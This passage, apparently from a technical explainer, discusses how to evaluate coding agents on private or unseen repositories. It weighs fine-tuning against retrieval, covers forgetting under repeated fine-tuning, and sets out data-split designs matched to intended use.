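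Private code is important for testing how much written guidance helps a coding agent. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) compares an agent with and without such guidance on SWE-bench Verified, and acknowledges that the model may have trained on the benchmark. If it did, some of the guidance would repeat what the model already knew, so the guidance could help more on a new repository.

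### Weights or prompt?

Training a model to store knowledge of a repository in its weights costs more at the start than having it read the code, but less per task. If specialising an agent costs $1,300 and saves 10 cents of reading per task, the training pays for itself after 13,000 tasks, which is realistic for a large company but not for a small team. A company with many repositories may also have to train and store a model for each one.

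Weights also go out of date. If the programmers rename `add_tax` to `apply_tax`, a search of the current code finds the new name, while a fine-tuned model may suggest the old one until someone retrains it. Written memory can also become outdated, but it is easier to correct.

Repeated fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it was trained on earlier. In *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023) removed certain library functions from Java code and pre-trained two small models on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on five groups of these functions, one after another. One model correctly predicted 58.4% of the calls to security functions just after training on them, but its accuracy on those calls had dropped by 23.4 percentage points after it had been trained on all five groups.

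Mixing 200 stored examples from earlier groups into each round reduced that loss to 10.6 points. Retraining on all the earlier data prevented the forgetting, but it took more computation and left the models worse at the newest group. These were small models trained on public libraries, so the figures may not apply to a large model kept up to date with one repository. Still, a team that regularly updates its model should test it on older parts of the code too.

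Fine-tuning turns an unseen repository into a seen one, so the score rises there, but the next new repository is no easier. Retrieval can raise scores on any repository, including those the model has seen, so a gap between seen and unseen repositories may remain. For example, in the Stack Overflow test, looking up code improved answers to both older and newer questions. Retrieval is the better first choice for a new or fast-changing repository. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a large, stable repository with heavy use, preferably alongside retrieval.

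### Matching the split to the use

Splitting data by repository may not be strict enough to test a tool meant to work on any organisation's code, because one organisation can own repositories in both the training and test sets. Arakelyan and colleagues found such organisations in CodeSearchNet and removed them from their organisation-level test. For a tool that a company trains on its own code, this overlap is realistic and belongs in the test.

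In each case below, the tool may also read the test repository during use, as long as it receives only files that existed before the change it has to predict. For a language model, the limits on training data apply to pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

| Intended use | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| The same repository | Its code up to a chosen date, with other code from before that date | Code that programmers first wrote after that date |
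| A new repository in the same company | The company's existing repositories and public code | Whole repositories from that company, preferably ones started after the training data end |
| Any repository | Repositories from many organisations | Whole repositories from other organisations, without forks or copied files |
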